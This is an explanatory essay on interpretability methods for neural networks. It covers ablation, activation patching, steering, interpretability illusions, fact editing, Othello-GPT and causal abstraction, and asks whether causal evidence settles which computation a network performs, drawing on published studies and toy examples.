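The output always equals $x$, and the network computes it through $m$. The value $c$ also equals $x$, but the output doesn't depend on it. Changing $d$ would change the output twice as much as an equal change to $m$, but $d$ is 0 on every input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) devised this network in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* to expose a problem with one kind of intervention. Since we know exactly how the network works, we can use it to check other kinds too.

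### Ablation

To *ablate* part of a network, a researcher runs the network on an input and replaces that part's activation with an uninformative value, such as zero or the part's average over many inputs. The later layers then run as usual, and the researcher compares the new output with the original. If the output gets worse, the part was necessary for the original output on that input, given that replacement. In the tiny network with $x = 1$, setting $m$ to zero changes $y$ from 1 to 0, while setting $c$ or $d$ to zero does not change $y$.

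The result of an intervention can depend on which value replaces the original. Suppose part of a network outputs 5 on every input, and later layers rely on that constant. Setting the 5 to zero may ruin the network's final output, even though the part carries no information about the input. Replacing the 5 with the part's average output, which is also 5, changes nothing.

A null result is also hard to interpret. If $y$ is the larger of two equal values $a$ and $b$, removing either one makes no difference, even though the network uses both. A less tidy version of this problem in language models is *self-repair*, in which later components partly compensate when a researcher ablates an earlier one. Earlier researchers had seen self-repair on narrow sets of prompts. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual attention heads, the parallel units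 that make up an attention module, and found self-repair across several model families and sizes, on text drawn from the whole training distribution. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. On some prompts the later components overcorrected, so that removing a head had the opposite of the expected effect.

Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms that partly compensate for removing a head. One is the network's final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Suppose the stream is $(6, 8)$, where the first number counts towards the right answer and one head supplied 3 of the 6. Dividing by the length, 10, gives 0.6 for the answer. Without the head, the stream is $(3, 8)$, with a length of about 8.5, so the answer gets 0.35 instead of the 0.30 expected from subtracting the head's share. The other mechanism is a small set of neurons that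 perform what they call anti-erasure. Roughly, these neurons normally cancel part of what the head writes, and they cancel less once the head is gone.

An ablation measures a part's contribution together with the rest of the system's response to losing it. That response can make the part look more important than it is. In experiments described by Hu and colleagues, temporarily silencing a brain region immediately stopped zebra finches from singing because the sudden change disrupted circuits downstream. Birds with permanent damage to the same region recovered their song.

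### Interchange interventions

An *interchange intervention*, or activation patch, replaces an activation with the value it takes on a different input. To find out where a model keeps the location of the Eiffel Tower, one can:

1. run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of some component;
2. run it on "The Colosseum is in", but insert the stored activation in place of the component's own;
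3. see whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

If patching a component's activation from the Paris prompt into the Colosseum run changes the answer to "Paris", this shows a kind of sufficiency: the component carries enough of the difference between the two prompts to change the answer with everything else in the run left alone. But the prompts differ in more than location, and the patch transfers every difference the component carries. We can't tell from one successful swap whether the component carries the city, the country, the identity of the monument or just the word "Paris" ready for output.

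The choice of the second input matters for the same reason. Some researchers use another landmark, and others add random noise to the landmark's name. A component that only signals "this is a famous building" might help the model recover from the noise, but swapping its value between the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum would change nothing, since the value is the same for both. Hu and colleagues cite 2024 work by Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda as evidence that patching results vary with the method of corruption and the metric used to score the output.

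### Steering

Steering needs no second input. The researcher adds some multiple of a direction to the activations, or holds a latent at a fixed value, and watches what the model writes. A positive result shows that changing the activations along that direction can change the output. It doesn't show that variation along that direction affects the output when the network runs normally. In the tiny network, adding 1 to $d$ raises the output by 2, while adding 1 to $m$ raises it by 1. Ranking the hidden values by steering effect would put $d$ first, although $d$ never varies in normal runs.

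Conversely, Joshi and colleagues mention directions that work well as probes but give unreliable results when researchers steer with them. The value $c$ is an extreme case, since it tracks $x$ perfectly but steering with it does nothing.

The evidence for the Golden Gate Bridge latent was stronger than steering alone would have provided, because its label fitted both the inputs that activated it and the effects of steering it. Neither $c$ nor $d$ would pass both tests, but unfortunately a combination of them would.

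### A direction that passes every test

If features are directions, researchers need to patch a direction without disturbing the rest of the activation. For a direction $v$ of length 1, patching from a source input into a base input gives

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + \left(v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}}\right) v$$

Take the source $x = 1$, with $h = (1, 1, 0)$, the base $x = 0$, with $h = (0, 0, 0)$, and the direction $v = (0, 1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes $c$ and $d$ and leaves out $m$. The source's extent along $v$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the base's is 0, so the patched activation is

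$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(0, 1, 1) = (0,\ 0.5,\ 0.5)$$

The output is $0 + 2(0.5) = 1$, exactly as if the patch had changed $x$ from 0 to 1. The unused value $c$ supplies the difference between the two inputs, and the patch converts half of it into a change in $d$, which has the power to move the output. The direction does just as well on the other tests:

| Quantity | Tracks $x$? | $y$ after ablation at $x=1$ (normally 1) | $y$ after adding 1 at $x=0$ (normally 0) | $y$ after patching from $x=1$ into $x=0$ (normally 0) |
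|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m$ | yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $c$ | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $d$ | no | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| $(c+d)/\sqrt{2}$ | yes | 0 | 1.41 | 1 |

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, and they found what they take to be a real case in GPT-2 Small. The model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had earlier traced this behavior to attention heads in layers 7 and 8, which write a signal about the position of the repeated name, and heads in later layers, which use that signal to attend to the other name and copy it. The MLP module in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing.

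The team then searched that MLP for a direction whose patching would make the model behave as if the names had changed places. They used *distributed alignment search*, which trains a direction on many pairs of prompts until patching it has the desired effect. Patching the direction they found reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent on average, measured as the difference between the names' scores before these are converted to probabilities. But this MLP has 3,072 hidden values and only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its dimensions can have no effect on anything later. When the team removed the part of the direction that lay in these dimensions, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. By contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7 per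 cent, and the reduction stayed above 120 per cent under the two corresponding checks. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They applied the removal test to $m$, the direction everyone agrees is the right one in the tiny network. The output responds only to the direction $(1, 0, 2)$, and the part of $m$ that lies along it is $(0.2, 0, 0.4)$. Patching along this part alone has only 20 per cent of the original effect, so by this test $m$ would count as an illusion too.

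The same calculation gives 40 per cent for the suspect direction, so it does better on the test than $m$. Wu and colleagues left the remainder at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1 restores the whole effect for $m$, although they expected it to make the result worse: patching along $(1, 0, 2)/\sqrt{5}$ gives $(0.2, 0, 0.4)$ and an output of 1. Rescaling also restores the whole effect for the suspect direction, because with one output there is only one direction left to patch. Neither version of the test can pick out the right direction in this network. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions, but the result for $m$ is a reason not to treat it as decisive.

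Their deeper objection is that the choice of hidden values was arbitrary to begin with. Let $a = (c+d)/\sqrt{2}$ and $b = (d-c)/\sqrt{2}$. Then

$$y = m + \sqrt{2}\,a + \sqrt{2}\,b = x + x - x$$

In these coordinates the network carries $x$ to the output twice and cancels one of the copies. The suspect direction is $a$, which does carry $x$, but $b$ normally cancels its contribution. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the tiny network. For GPT-2 they argue that cancelling copies are the less likely explanation, because they found similar directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. It would also be surprising if every MLP between two communicating heads contained a pair of strong signals that happened to cancel.

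The two groups also disagree about whether patching the MLP direction had much effect. It changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which Wu and colleagues read as a failure to find anything. They point out that a drop in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50 per cent on the score-based metric. This is true, but the model normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7 per cent reduction on that metric lowers those odds to roughly 6 to 1. The effect is real but too small to change the answer by itself. Makelov and colleagues argued in their original paper that such an effect matters, because several components often contribute to one signal and three effects of this size together would change the answer.

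A successful patch along a trained direction still doesn't show that the network normally uses that direction. Wu and colleagues would presumably agree, since they say that several different simple models can fit one network. The random-weights result seems to me the strongest evidence for this, because if a method succeeds on an MLP that has learned nothing, its success can't show what a trained MLP has learned. Further checks can narrow down which directions the network uses. The two groups' results agree on the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues' own direction changed the answer about 70 per cent of the time.

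### Activations that never occur

Patching the suspect direction produces $(0, 0.5, 0.5)$, an activation that no input produces, but this doesn't rule the direction out. Patching $m$ produces $(1, 0, 0)$, which no input produces either, since $m$ and $c$ are always equal. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that such activations are common. Suppose a class of inputs fills a disc of radius $r$ in activation space. Combining the first coordinate of one point with the second coordinate of another can give a point $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre, outside the disc. The same can happen with nearly any shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also examined three methods used on language models: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and distributed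 alignment search. In each case, the altered activations were measurably further from the natural ones than natural samples are from each other.

Grant and colleagues argue that whether this matters depends on the claim. The patch on $m$ is harmless if the claim is about what produces the output, because only $c$ has an unnatural value and the output ignores $c$. The harmful cases are those in which the unnatural activation opens a route that normally stays closed. They give an example with three hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network assigns an input to class A if the units' total is above zero:

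$$
\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\
u_2 &= \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5)\\
u_3 &= \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)
\end{aligned}
$$

Class A inputs produce the activations $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, with totals of 0.25 (from $u_1$) and 0.5 (from $u_2$). Class B inputs produce $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$, both with totals of 0. The average difference between the classes is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding it to the first B activation gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, with a total of 0.5, and the network now answers A. The entire 0.5 comes from $u_3$, which is zero on every natural input, although a researcher would probably conclude that she had found the direction that distinguishes A from B. If one moves the patched activation to the nearest mixture of real A activations, $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, the total drops to zero and the network no longer answers A.

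Such a change can also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the same patch gives answer A as long as a separate context value stays below 0.75. Above that, the patched network switches to a third class, C, even though the unpatched network would never produce C at those context values. Ruling out such effects would require testing every context, which isn't feasible.

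Grant and colleagues partly address this problem by adding a penalty when they train the direction to be patched. For each patch, they average real activations from inputs that already have the desired combination of properties, and the penalty grows with the patched activation's distance from that average. On a small synthetic task, they also trained directions only to bring patched activations close to these averages, without rewarding the intended effect on the output. The distance between natural and patched activations was then 0.007, against 0.032 for directions trained only on the output, and patches still had the intended effect more than 99 per cent of the time. Directions that kept patched activations closer to natural ones also transferred better to classes left out of training. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, a mild penalty reduced the distance without making the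 patches less accurate. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that patches avoid hidden routes.

Steering is especially prone to this problem. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiply a feature's value by as much as 15, and the Golden Gate steering experiment also went far beyond the observed range. Someone who only wants to change what the model writes may not care which route the effect takes, but an explanation of what the model does without steering depends on it.

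### Finding a fact and changing it

Editing a fact in a model looks like a good way to check a claim about where the model stores it. If the fact is stored in layer 6, editing layer 6 should change it, and editing other layers should work less well. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly.

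To locate each fact, the researchers used *causal tracing*, a form of patching. They added noise to the subject of a prompt, which in one example cut the probability of "Seattle" as the location of the Space Needle from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring MLP layers and measured how much of the lost probability came back. Separately, they made the model give a false answer using ROME, an editing method that alters one weight matrix in a chosen layer. ROME's designers had chosen layer 6 for this model based on averaged tracing results.

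At layer 6, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Across layers, the choice of layer to edit explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 per cent. Part of the reason may be that ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation to predict. But tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 per cent, even with other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. It helped most clearly when the editing task used the same noisy prompts as tracing, and even then the choice of layer mattered far more.

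Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing can still be right, but about a different question from editing, namely which activations carry the fact during a normal run. They also suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Makelov and colleagues offer a mechanism. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention on a single direction, and the intervention stops working if one removes the part of the direction that has no effect on the MLP's output. So an edit can succeed through a normally inactive route, in a layer that never held the fact. Changing the model's answer may be all an editor wants, but it isn't evidence about where the fact was.

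### Othello-GPT

The best-known attempt to build a case from several kinds of evidence concerns Othello-GPT, a small transformer. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. The training data included neither pictures of the board nor the rules. They wanted to know whether the model still kept track of the board or relied only on patterns in the lists.

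The first experiments used probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network. Linear probes got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong, while probes with an extra non-linear layer got fewer than 2 per cent wrong. But a non-linear probe can do some computation itself, so the network might have computed the board state or only kept enough of the move list for the probe to compute it. The same kind of probe did much worse on a network with random weights, which is some evidence against the second explanation.

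Li and colleagues then adjusted the activations until the probe's output for a chosen square changed to a different disc, and the network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could reach. Activations for an impossible board can't arise naturally, so the worry about hidden routes applies fully. But an accidental route would have to reproduce the rules of Othello across many squares and positions, which is much less plausible than an accidental flip between two answers.

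In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes work well after all if each disc is labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. The players alternate, so a direction for "mine" means black on one move and white on the next, and a linear probe for colour can't account for the switch. Pushing activations along the new directions changed the predicted moves about as reliably as the earlier, more complicated method. The new probes could do little computing, so this was better evidence that the information was already there in a form that later layers could use. It also changed the description of that information from colour to ownership, although the earlier interventions had worked under the old description too.

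Later doubts were mostly about how the network works out the board state. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, an informal study from 2024, reported signs that it relies on many narrow rules, each suited to certain local patterns of discs and moves, rather than a single general procedure for updating the board. That is compatible with all the earlier interventions, in which researchers changed the state of a square and observed what happened afterwards. Those interventions showed that later layers depend on these directions, but not how earlier layers set them or whether earlier layers set them correctly in unusual positions.

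### Causal relevance and causal role

Hu and colleagues call the first kind of finding *causal relevance* (changing this part changes the behaviour) and distinguish it from *causal role*, which is what the part does. Joshi and colleagues draw a similar line for a chatbot's refusals. If altering some activations makes the model refuse, this supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't support calling those activations *the* refusal mechanism, or expecting the result to hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals). Rerunning a single successful jailbreak can also show that a certain change would have stopped it. This is a stronger claim about that prompt, but it isn't evidence about other prompts.

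A head can matter to a signal without carrying it alone, as the heads that signal name position in GPT-2 show. Wu and colleagues trained a direction across all the heads in one layer, then repeated the training with each head left out in turn. Leaving out head 6 or head 10 did the most damage, in agreement with the earlier circuit analysis. But a direction confined to head 6 never changed the answer, and one confined to both heads changed it less than 20 per cent of the time. The signal is spread over the whole layer, although these two heads matter more than the others.

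Hu and colleagues say that to establish a part's role, researchers should state what operation it performs and work out which later quantities should change as a result, when they should change, and which should stay the same. Makelov and colleagues did some of this for their residual-stream direction. If later heads use it to determine which name to attend to, it should point roughly the same way as the direction to which those heads' attention is most sensitive. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.78, against about 0.03 for random directions. The effect also held for names and sentence templates held out of training. This is much better evidence for a role than a changed answer would be, because we would have no reason to expect an accidental route to the right output to pass through those heads in that way.

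Even so, we can state the finding without saying that the direction represents anything. Its value depends on the order of the names, and changing the value moves the later heads' attention from one name to the other, at least on sentences of this kind and for the replacements that the team tried. Interventions are enough to support this causal reading, as long as it includes those conditions. Many philosophers hold that a state must be used in a way like this to count as a representation, so the experiments may be part of a case for the representational reading. But a representation can also be wrong, and these experiments give us no basis for calling a value wrong. When a patch makes the tiny network output 1 for the input 0, the measurements are equally consistent with saying that the network misrepresented its input and with saying only that changing a number changed the output.

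## Does causal structure settle which computation a network performs?

Patching a direction tests one internal quantity at a time. Researchers who report a circuit usually claim more than such a test can show, because they claim that the network solves a task by a particular series of steps. *Causal abstraction* defines precisely what such a claim means. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use it to answer an old question in philosophy: what must be true of a physical system for it to carry out a given computation? Their definition uses only variables and interventions. If only one computation fits the definition for each network, researchers can find circuits first and ask later whether the parts represent anything. If several fit, something besides causal structure must determine which one the network performs, and some philosophers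 think this should be what the parts represent.

### Matching interventions

A *causal model* is a set of variables, each with a mechanism, a function that computes its value from those of other variables. Input variables depend on no others, so we set their values directly. Running a model $M$ means computing all the values in order, and $\text{Run}(M)$ is the result. Algorithms and neural networks both fit this description. An intervention $i$ replaces some mechanisms, in the simplest case with constants, and gives a new model $M_i$.

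Let $L$ be the network and $H$ the algorithm. To compare them, we need a map $\tau$ from the values of $L$'s variables to the values of $H$'s variables, and a map $\omega$ from interventions on $L$ to interventions on $H$. Then $H$ is an *exact transformation* of $L$ if

$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and describe the result in the algorithm's terms. On the right, we make the matching intervention on the algorithm and run that instead. If the two sides always agree, the algorithm correctly predicts what the network does and also what it would do if someone altered it.

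A *constructive abstraction* is a simple kind of exact transformation. We sort the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the algorithm, though some network variables may belong to no group. For each group, a rule turns the values of its variables into a value of the corresponding algorithm variable.

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a task that psychologists use to test relational reasoning in infants and animals. The input is two pairs of items, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one does. The algorithm $M$ first sets $B_1$ to 1 if the first pair matches and $B_2$ to 1 if the second pair matches. It then sets the answer $C$ to 1 if $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal.

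Their network has hand-picked weights. Its first hidden layer has two units per pair:

$$
\begin{aligned}
h_1 &= \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), & h_2 &= \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)\\
h_3 &= \text{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), & h_4 &= \text{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)
\end{aligned}
$$

Let $a = h_1 + h_2 = |x_1 - x_2|$ and $b = h_3 + h_4 = |x_3 - x_4|$. After a second hidden layer, the output is

$$y = \text{ReLU}\big(|a-b| - 0.99(a+b)\big)$$

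and $y = 0$ means "yes". The paper prints the 0.99 with a plus sign, but then two mismatched pairs would give 1.98 and the answer "no", so the sign has to be a minus. With the minus, the network is right for all inputs made up of zeros and ones. For other numbers it goes wrong when both pairs differ but one difference is more than 199 times the other.

To match the algorithm to the network, we assign $h_1$ and $h_2$ to $B_1$, $h_3$ and $h_4$ to $B_2$, and $y$ to $C$. A pair of units counts as 1 if its two values are equal. In the input $x = (1,1,0,1)$, the first pair matches and the second doesn't. The network computes $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and $y = 1 - 0.99 = 0.01$, which means "no". We then patch in the values of $h_3$ and $h_4$ from an input whose second pair matches, such as $(0,1,1,1)$. Both values are 0, so $b = 0$ and $y = 0$, which means "yes". The algorithm gives the same result, because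 changing $B_2$ from 0 to 1 makes it equal to $B_1$. For inputs of zeros and ones, the network and the algorithm also agree on every other swap of this kind, because the later layers use only $a$ and $b$.

### Re-describing the variables

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show what can go wrong with a network that computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$":

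$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

The network answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$. Suppose we match $h_1$ to the first input, $x_1$. On the input $(0,1)$, the hidden values are $(-0.34, 0.94)$. If we patch in the value of $h_1$ from $(1,1)$, which is 0.60, the total is 1.54 and the answer stays "false". But if $x_1$ itself had changed to 1, the answer would have been "true". The weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees. If we rotate the hidden values back before patching, the first coordinate equals $x_1$, and changing it to 1 raises the total to 1.88, so the answer becomes "true". The first match failed because we had described the hidden layer using $h_1$ and $h_2$ instead of the rotated-back coordinates.

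A reversible re-description of this kind is a *translation*, and it need not be a rotation. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a longer treatment of the theory, gives the example of writing a whole number as its digits. Changing the tens digit of 4,362 to 9 gives 4,392 and leaves the other digits alone, so it counts as an intervention on a single variable. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. Whether a system implements an algorithm then depends on which translations are permitted, and they leave that open.

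Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to train a single direction, but the method can also learn a full rotation of the activations. It patches chosen coordinates of the rotated activations, then rotates the result back. Training adjusts the rotation to make the network's outputs match those of the algorithm under the corresponding intervention. The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. The original method required researchers to fix the number of coordinates in advance, and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns it.

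On a small network trained on the equality task, Geiger, Wu and colleagues reached 100 per cent accuracy for the algorithm with $B_1$ and $B_2$. They could not find a perfect match when they used groups of neurons directly. They also reached 100 per cent on a language model trained to judge whether one sentence entails another, where the sentences differ in a single word. The algorithm had one inner variable, for whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". When they examined the part of the activation matched to this variable, it separated into one part for each word. The network had stored the two words there and not the relation between them, although every swap had given the result the algorithm predicted. The comparisons in the equality network did not separate into parts in this way.

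Geiger, Harding and Icard's circuit $M^*$ raises the same difficulty in a purer form. It also solves the equality task, but with different inner variables. $D_1$ is 1 if the first pair matches. $D_2$ is 1 if the two pairs are alike, and the circuit computes it from all four inputs in one step. The answer is a copy of $D_2$. No variable stores whether the second pair matches, but we can work it out from the two that exist:

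| First pair | Second pair | $D_1$ | $D_2$ | Is $D_1 = D_2$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matches | matches | 1 | 1 | yes |
| matches | differs | 1 | 0 | no |
| differs | matches | 0 | 0 | yes |
| differs | differs | 0 | 1 | no |

The last column is $B_2$. Replacing $D_2$ with this column is reversible and turns $M^*$ into $M$, so every intervention on $M$ has a counterpart in $M^*$, though some are complicated. To set $B_2$ to 1, one rewires $D_2$ to copy $D_1$. To set $B_1$ to 0, one holds $D_1$ at 0 and replaces $D_2$'s mechanism with one that checks whether the third and fourth items differ.

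$M^*$ contains the information about whether the second pair matches, and someone who knows the translation can change that information without changing anything else that $M$ keeps track of. This is some reason to say that $M^*$ computes whether the second pair matches, but nothing in the circuit need ever compare the third item with the fourth. If the inputs are zeros and ones, the pairs are alike (both match or neither does) exactly when the number of ones is even, so a device could produce $D_2$ by counting the ones. In that case, the only comparison that yields $B_2$ is between $D_1$ and $D_2$, and the researcher makes it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that agreement under interventions doesn't settle where in a network a variable of the algorithm is. In $M^*$, we can locate $B_2$ only in the relation between $D_1$ and $D_2$.

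### Any algorithm for the task

If translations can do some of the work, how much can they do? Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on translations, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, perhaps an endless one, as texts do.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
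3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order.
5. The network gives the right answers on the task.

The result covers interchange interventions, the kind researchers mostly use. None of its conditions is very demanding. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second condition, if one ignores rounding.

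The theorem holds, roughly, because an unrestricted translation can carry out the algorithm by itself. The second condition ensures that an activation identifies the input that produced it, so the translation can recover the input and compute what the algorithm would output after a given swap. The third condition guarantees that some activation makes the network produce that output, and the translation can select it. The network only has to provide a distinct activation for each input and a way to produce each output.

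Proving that a translation exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so the team also trained some. These were reversible neural networks, which are more powerful than the rotations they were compared with. On the equality task, rotations matched the two-comparison algorithm much less well in the network's third layer than in earlier ones. With the more powerful translations, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so there was no longer a difference between layers that might indicate where the network makes its comparisons. Accuracy was above 80 per cent even on a network with random weights.

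They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the name-completion task that Makelov and colleagues had studied in GPT-2. The algorithm had one inner variable, for the order in which the names appear. It could be matched even to the two smallest models, which never learn the task, and the match was perfect for models of every size with random weights. The largest model starts to get the task right around step 3,000 of training. An eight-layer translation matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly from the start of training, whereas rotations came close only once training had finished. These results go beyond the theorem, since a model that can't do the task fails its fifth condition.

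On the equality task, training failed for one algorithm, which copies the first item and does everything else in a single step. Accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of translation, probably because the reversible networks were too small. Training failed only in this case, though Geiger, Harding and Icard write as if it had failed to find the translations in general.

Philosophers call this sort of result a *triviality argument*. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) used such arguments against the view that a system performs a computation whenever its states can be paired with the computation's states. On that view, a rock runs a program if we can pair the rock's successive states with the program's. David Chalmers answered that the parts of the system must correspond to parts of the computation, and must depend on one another in the same way even in situations that never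 arise. Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise, but Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that meeting it still doesn't settle which computation a network performs. The theorem is narrower than the older arguments in that it applies only to networks that already solve the task, so it doesn't imply that a chess program is also a spelling checker. But it leaves open how the network reaches its answers, which is what circuit research tries to find out.

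### Competing circuits in small networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found many competing explanations even without exotic translations. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to search exhaustively.

They first looked for circuits that gave all the right answers when run alone, and found 85. For each circuit, they listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that fitted the neurons' activations, and found 535.8 on average. They also searched in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that passed every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Algorithms for this task can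 differ in ways that matter for understanding how the network works. One might check for "either" and rule out "both", while another might check for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first".

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the team found 3,209 valid circuits.

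These counts include circuits that differ by only one connection as separate circuits, so they probably overstate the number of substantially different explanations. The networks are also tiny, and Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models might behave differently, though they say someone would have to show why. Still, it is hard to dismiss two different algorithms that both match the same network perfectly. Choosing the simplest circuit didn't narrow the explanations to one either. The researchers think a stricter test might help, because scores based on interchange interventions don't require a causal reason for leaving components out of an explanation.

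### Allowing only linear translations

Most researchers already restrict themselves to rotations or other linear maps, and they can defend this without mentioning content. Later layers take weighted sums of the activations they receive, so they can easily use a quantity that lies along a direction. The restriction also excludes the translation from $M^*$ to $M$, because a weighted sum of $D_1$ and $D_2$ can't compute whether they are equal. And in Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the success of rotations tracked the model's progress on the task fairly closely. They found this suggestive but said they couldn't turn the intuition into an argument. A strict rule allowing only linear maps would also miss any quantity that a network stores non-linearly.

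*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author, shows that linear maps can mislead too. It starts with two directions in a network. Inputs of two kinds fall on different sides along the first, and moving an activation along the second changes the output. If the two kinds are far enough apart, an invertible linear map provably exists under which swapping values along the first direction moves the activation along the second, even if the network never connects them. This resembles the suspect direction in the tiny network with $m$, $c$ and $d$, but there the steering part $d$ was always zero in normal runs. Here the network may regularly use the second direction, so the patched activation can be one that it might reach on other inputs.

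They built an absurd case to demonstrate this. In English, the subject's gender doesn't affect whether the verb is singular or plural. They nevertheless trained a map on the language model Pythia 1B under which patching in a woman for a man made the model favour "are" over "is". The map was a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates. This case is easy to recognise as spurious because the model doesn't normally write "are" after "the woman".

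Their second case is more worrying because it involves a step that people do use in addition. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might store the fact that the units sum to more than nine, so it has to carry a one. Patching in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should then change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had found no such quantity, but the slightly more flexible maps found one. When the team deleted the two dimensions that the map used, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1. Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that other components might have compensated for the loss, but the test gives little reason to think that the model uses this quantity to add.

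Plotting the two coordinates gave another warning sign. In both suspicious cases, the two kinds of prompt separated along one diagonal and the outputs changed along the other. In the real case, where the verb depends on whether the subject is singular or plural, each kind of prompt already lay in the region that produced its own output. So further causal evidence can rule out some of the bad maps that linearity allows, but it doesn't give us a general rule for which maps to allow.

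### Testing on new inputs

A translation that does the algorithm's computation for the network may have to learn it case by case, so researchers can also try to detect it by testing it on new cases. In one of Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the powerful translations for the name task failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that a translation exists for the whole set of inputs but not that anyone could learn it from a sample.

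The gender map worked on held-out test sentences, but many of the non-linear translations did too. Success on more examples of the same kind is therefore weak evidence that the network runs the proposed algorithm. A better test is whether the algorithm predicts where the network will succeed and fail on unfamiliar versions of the task.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, predicted whether a model's answer would be correct by checking whether the causal variables they had found took on the expected values. The tasks included symbol manipulation, factual recall and instruction following. On unfamiliar inputs, this method beat methods that used internal quantities chosen without regard to their causal role. One task, as Geiger, Harding and Icard describe it, was to judge whether a price lies between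 two numbers, with the price sometimes in an unfamiliar currency. Roughly, the model was right when it fitted the new price into the procedure it already used. These results are good evidence that some causal variables are worth finding, but a comparison with non-causal quantities doesn't help us choose between two algorithms that fit equally well.

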